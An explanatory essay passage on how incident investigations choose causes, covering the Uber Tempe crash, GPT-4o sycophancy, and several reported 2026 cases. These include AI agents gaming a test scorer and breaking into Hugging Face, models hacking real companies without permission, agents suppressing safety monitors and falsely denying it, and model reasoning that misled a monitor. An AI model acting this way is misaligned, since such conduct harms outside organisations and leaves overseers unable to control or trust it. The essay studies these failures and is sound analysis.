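To find that out, a lender could randomly assign refused applicants to receive different lawful letters, such as four short reasons or a few counterfactuals, and follow what happened to them. Researchers could base their measures on the laws' aims. The Court of Justice wanted people to be able to contest decisions, so researchers could count how many wrong refusals applicants get overturned. Under the 2023 circular, notices are meant to help people improve their credit and correct lenders' mistakes, so researchers could also count corrected records and successful new applications. Regulation B doesn't require either of the explanations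 that Ahn and Alikhani's participants preferred for a loan refusal, a counterfactual or a comparison with a successful applicant. Nobody has established whether real applicants would do better with those explanations than with the four reasons the commentary recommends.

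## Investigations of AI incidents

After a fatal crash or a break-in, investigators have to explain the event to engineers, regulators and the public, whereas a refusal letter explains one decision to one person, who mostly wants to know what to do next. The causes investigators choose to emphasise affect who gets blamed and what gets repaired.

### A fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

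The NTSB separates a "probable cause" from "contributing factors". According to BTW Media, the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. Visual Expert, a website about human perception and error, lists the contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk;
- its ineffective oversight of operators;
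- its lack of adequate ways to keep operators from becoming complacent;
- the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired;
- insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

The NTSB attributed Uber's three failings to an inadequate safety culture.

The NTSB also examined the software's own errors, which are not on this list. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its label for her kept changing between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber also kept emergency braking disabled while its software was driving, and relied on the operator to step in.

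Smart Cities Dive reported that the car didn't stop because Uber hadn't programmed it to react to jaywalkers. This is compatible with the NTSB's probable cause because the two explanations have different foils. The operator's use of her phone explains why she didn't brake, as an attentive operator might have, while the lack of programming for jaywalkers explains why the car didn't brake by itself. In van Fraassen's example, a barrister and a carriage-builder disagree about the cause of a road death in the same way.

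Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the main problem was the operator's phone use, Uber could dismiss the operator and hire a more careful one. If it was complacency, Uber would need to change how it supervised all its operators. If it was the software, Uber's engineers would need to rewrite the part that predicts where people will walk.

Visual Expert finds the NTSB's choice of probable cause surprising, because the NTSB accepted research showing that people who monitor highly automated vehicles become less vigilant even in fairly short sessions. The objection is persuasive if the aim is to prevent crashes. Another operator might have stopped paying attention too, so Uber's supervision was a more stable cause of the crash than this operator's phone use. She could still deserve blame, but that is a separate question. An engineer who reads the whole finding will see Uber's failings,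 while someone who hears only the probable cause will probably think the crash was one person's fault.

The second-by-second history of the software's labels must have come from Uber's data. The NTSB normally works with the companies it investigates. For example, it lists Waymo as a party to its 2026 investigation of a Waymo car that hit a student. The NTSB says it intends to issue safety recommendations in that case.

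### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, gave one main cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer, called that explanation relatively thin but compared the one that followed to a good postmortem of a service outage.

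OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to a model, including new ways of using people's feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model during training for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

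The foil is the previous version of GPT-4o, so the explanation can leave out whatever the two versions share. For example, OpenAI already considered whether users liked a response when it chose rewards before this update. That doesn't explain why the update was worse, but someone who asks why chatbots flatter people at all would need to know it.

Combined causes are hard to identify by testing one change at a time. Suppose an update contains three changes, and the model becomes sycophantic only when all three are present. Removing any one would prevent the problem, so all three are difference-makers and no single one is *the* cause. If any two are enough, the problem remains when one is removed, so a but-for test wrongly finds that none of the three was a cause. To distinguish these cases, a developer could train eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes. OpenAI didn't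 publish a comparison like this, so it could justify saying only that the changes "may have" contributed to the sycophancy.

OpenAI also explained why it had released the update rather than holding it back. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the favourable results.

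This second explanation was more useful for repairs. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the quantitative results are good. It could do both without knowing which change to the training had mattered most. Outsiders couldn't check either explanation, because only OpenAI had the training records and knew what the testers had said.

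### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

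Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would check how they had got the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes. The attack therefore seems to have depended partly on a false belief about the test.

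To study the motives, the investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits:

| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 | About 60% |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 | About 30% |

At least 86 of the 100 must have expressed both motives, so the contrast is one of emphasis and doesn't divide the agents into two groups. Wijk and colleagues say the motives were often hard to separate, since an agent could want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The evidence comes from the agents' stated reasons, which can omit causes.

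Even so, the contrast is useful to engineers. Hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them. Removing the tasks that nobody can solve as intended might help more. The test's creators estimate that these make up roughly 30–40% of the total. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its instructions but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

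OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, although the agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after then. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had sometimes been trained to work together, which might explain why they helped one another so readily, but the investigators were not authorised to pursue this.

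In a broader technical report of its own, OpenAI tried to reconstruct the agents' activity and understand why its safeguards had failed. Fortune (2026) describes the report as a full account of events from before the attack to the days after it. But Wijk and colleagues didn't see the report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it, so the part of the explanation that most concerns OpenAI's own conduct had the least outside scrutiny.

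The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They spoke in some depth to nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far more than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Its analysis often took the viewpoint of the agents under review, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive.

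OpenAI had shut down the model behind the other 95%, so nobody could rerun those agents to see whether they would still have attacked if they had known how the scoring worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

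### How Anthropic revised its explanation

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during hacking tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In its first account, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three such incidents. At that stage, it thought they were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, which had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

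In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what the models had written. It instead attributed the intrusions partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and partly to recklessness.

Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments on the transcripts. Its researchers would take a transcript up to a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue. For Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, they got these results:

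| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model still acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| Added an instruction prohibiting access | 0% |

Whether the company was real made little difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted that it was, but whether the model had permission made a large difference. An explanation that cited only the configuration error would have left out the effect of permission.

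The results for Claude Mythos 5 were more worrying. At one decision point, stronger evidence that its surroundings were real made it acknowledge that possibility more often, rising from about 11% to 88% of runs. But it continued to act outside the test in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger evidence. Telling it outright that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its stated belief that everything was simulated therefore explained at best a small part of its behavior, except when the evidence left no room for doubt.

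That stated belief also misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it did not. It did better without the reasoning because the model's account of its own behaviour was a bad explanation.

Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" of the incidents, and believes they wouldn't have happened if its partner's test environment had been properly isolated. As in Tempe, the quickest cause to state is also one of the easiest to fix. But isolating the test environment would not make the models any less likely to act recklessly if another safeguard failed.

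Anthropic looked for causes in training by comparing the released Mythos 5 with a version that had more training on respecting limits, for example by giving up on impossible tasks. Both versions came from the same half-trained model. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the released version averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. Anthropic found no single root cause, but concluded that leaving some of this training out of Mythos 5 had been a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

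This is better evidence about training than OpenAI offered in 2025, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the result. But the scenarios were simulated and another AI model did the scoring, so we can't tell whether the better-trained version would have stopped during the real incident.

### A case with no satisfying explanation

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing ordinary programming work had weakened the system that monitors its agents for misbehaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), a researcher had told one agent not to post any messages in a workplace chat. The agent first decided that the instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed that decision and had them suppressed. The other agent removed a monitor while copying some code, and denied it when the user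 asked.

OpenAI said it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company was still investigating whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The false denial seems to count against simple overzealousness, but an agent could also deny an action because it had lost track of what it had done.

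OpenAI plans to use pairs of similar tests, repeatedly rerun agents from the same point, and examine their internal states. A good pair of tests would address the contrastive question of why an agent removed a monitor rather than another component. For example, one task could give an agent a weak excuse to remove a monitor, and the other could give the same excuse to remove an ordinary tool. If agents removed both equally often, they would probably be interpreting instructions too freely. If they mostly removed the monitor, that would suggest a tendency to evade oversight.

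Without waiting for an answer, OpenAI updated the program that reviews its agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. This was sensible because the block is useful under either hypothesis, but OpenAI would need to know which hypothesis was right before it could change the training with any confidence. Its admission that it doesn't know also misleads readers less than Anthropic's July explanation did.

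### What each audience can do with the reports

These reports are most useful to engineers. Those at other companies can add a test for sycophancy, check a benchmark for impossible tasks, or try the same model with and without clear limits on its authority. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can look for causes it missed.

Regulators learn less from the AI companies' reports than from the NTSB's. The NTSB investigates to recommend changes, and in the Tempe case it listed a state agency's weak oversight as a contributing factor. A regulator who wants to know whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions can't find out from Wijk and colleagues, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. If OpenAI answered it, the regulator would have reason to demand records and would still need to see them.

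Members of the public can use incident reports to decide how far to trust a product, or whether to support or oppose new rules. For instance, someone who took ChatGPT's advice in April 2025, when it was flattering users, could reconsider that advice. Most people couldn't use a table of resampled transcripts. A short explanation is enough for these purposes, but only if someone independent has checked the detailed explanation behind it.

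### Why an investigation needs more access

Suppose a lender refuses Ana a loan because she missed payments. If it tells her this accurately, she doesn't need to see its emails. But if the lender wrongly refused thousands of people after changing its formula, an investigator would need to know what had changed, who approved it, what the tests had shown and whether anyone had objected. The investigator has to find the causes that would produce the same mistake again and rule out rival explanations, which takes more than the single correct cause that is enough for Ana.

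The investigator also can't rely on what the people or systems involved say about themselves. One of OpenAI's agents gave a false account when asked, and Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded a monitor that nothing was wrong. To test such accounts, the investigator needs complete records and, ideally, the ability to rerun the model with one thing changed. Anthropic's staff had both, while Wijk and colleagues had most of the relevant records but no access to the main model.

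Outside investigators are starting to get more access. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks, see transcripts from outside the periods in question, and speak to employees who may share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. It wants those investigations to cover how training and deployment produced the models' motives, a topic OpenAI's terms had excluded.

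### Hindsight, selection and reruns

Once we know how a case ended, some of the evidence looks like an obvious warning. To judge how strong a warning it was, we need to know how often the same evidence appeared when nothing went wrong. OpenAI now thinks it should have taken more seriously its testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. But if testers felt the same about every update that turned out fine, their unease would be a poor reason to stop a release. The operator's phone in Tempe raises the same problem, because an investigation that starts from a crash doesn't count the trips on which operators looked away and nothing happened.

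Published cases are also a biased sample because companies mostly choose which ones to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Even a company that wants to disclose everything can miss cases, as Anthropic did when its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set containing the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as severe.

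A few cases are a weak basis for comparing models. Anthropic warned in July, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It still highlighted the one in which a model had recognised a real target and stopped without being told to. When researchers later restarted that model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop had been mostly luck.

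Investigators who have the AI model and the transcript of an incident can repeat its final moments many times. They can't do this with a human operator, because they can't return a driver to the same situation with the same memories. The repetition is imperfect because the model continues from harmful actions already in the transcript, which may make further harm more likely, and because another AI model has to invent the replies from the outside world.

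Starting from the beginning avoids the first problem but not the second. Anthropic built a simulated version of the test, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those runs, the model treated at least part of its surroundings as fake, which was correct this time.
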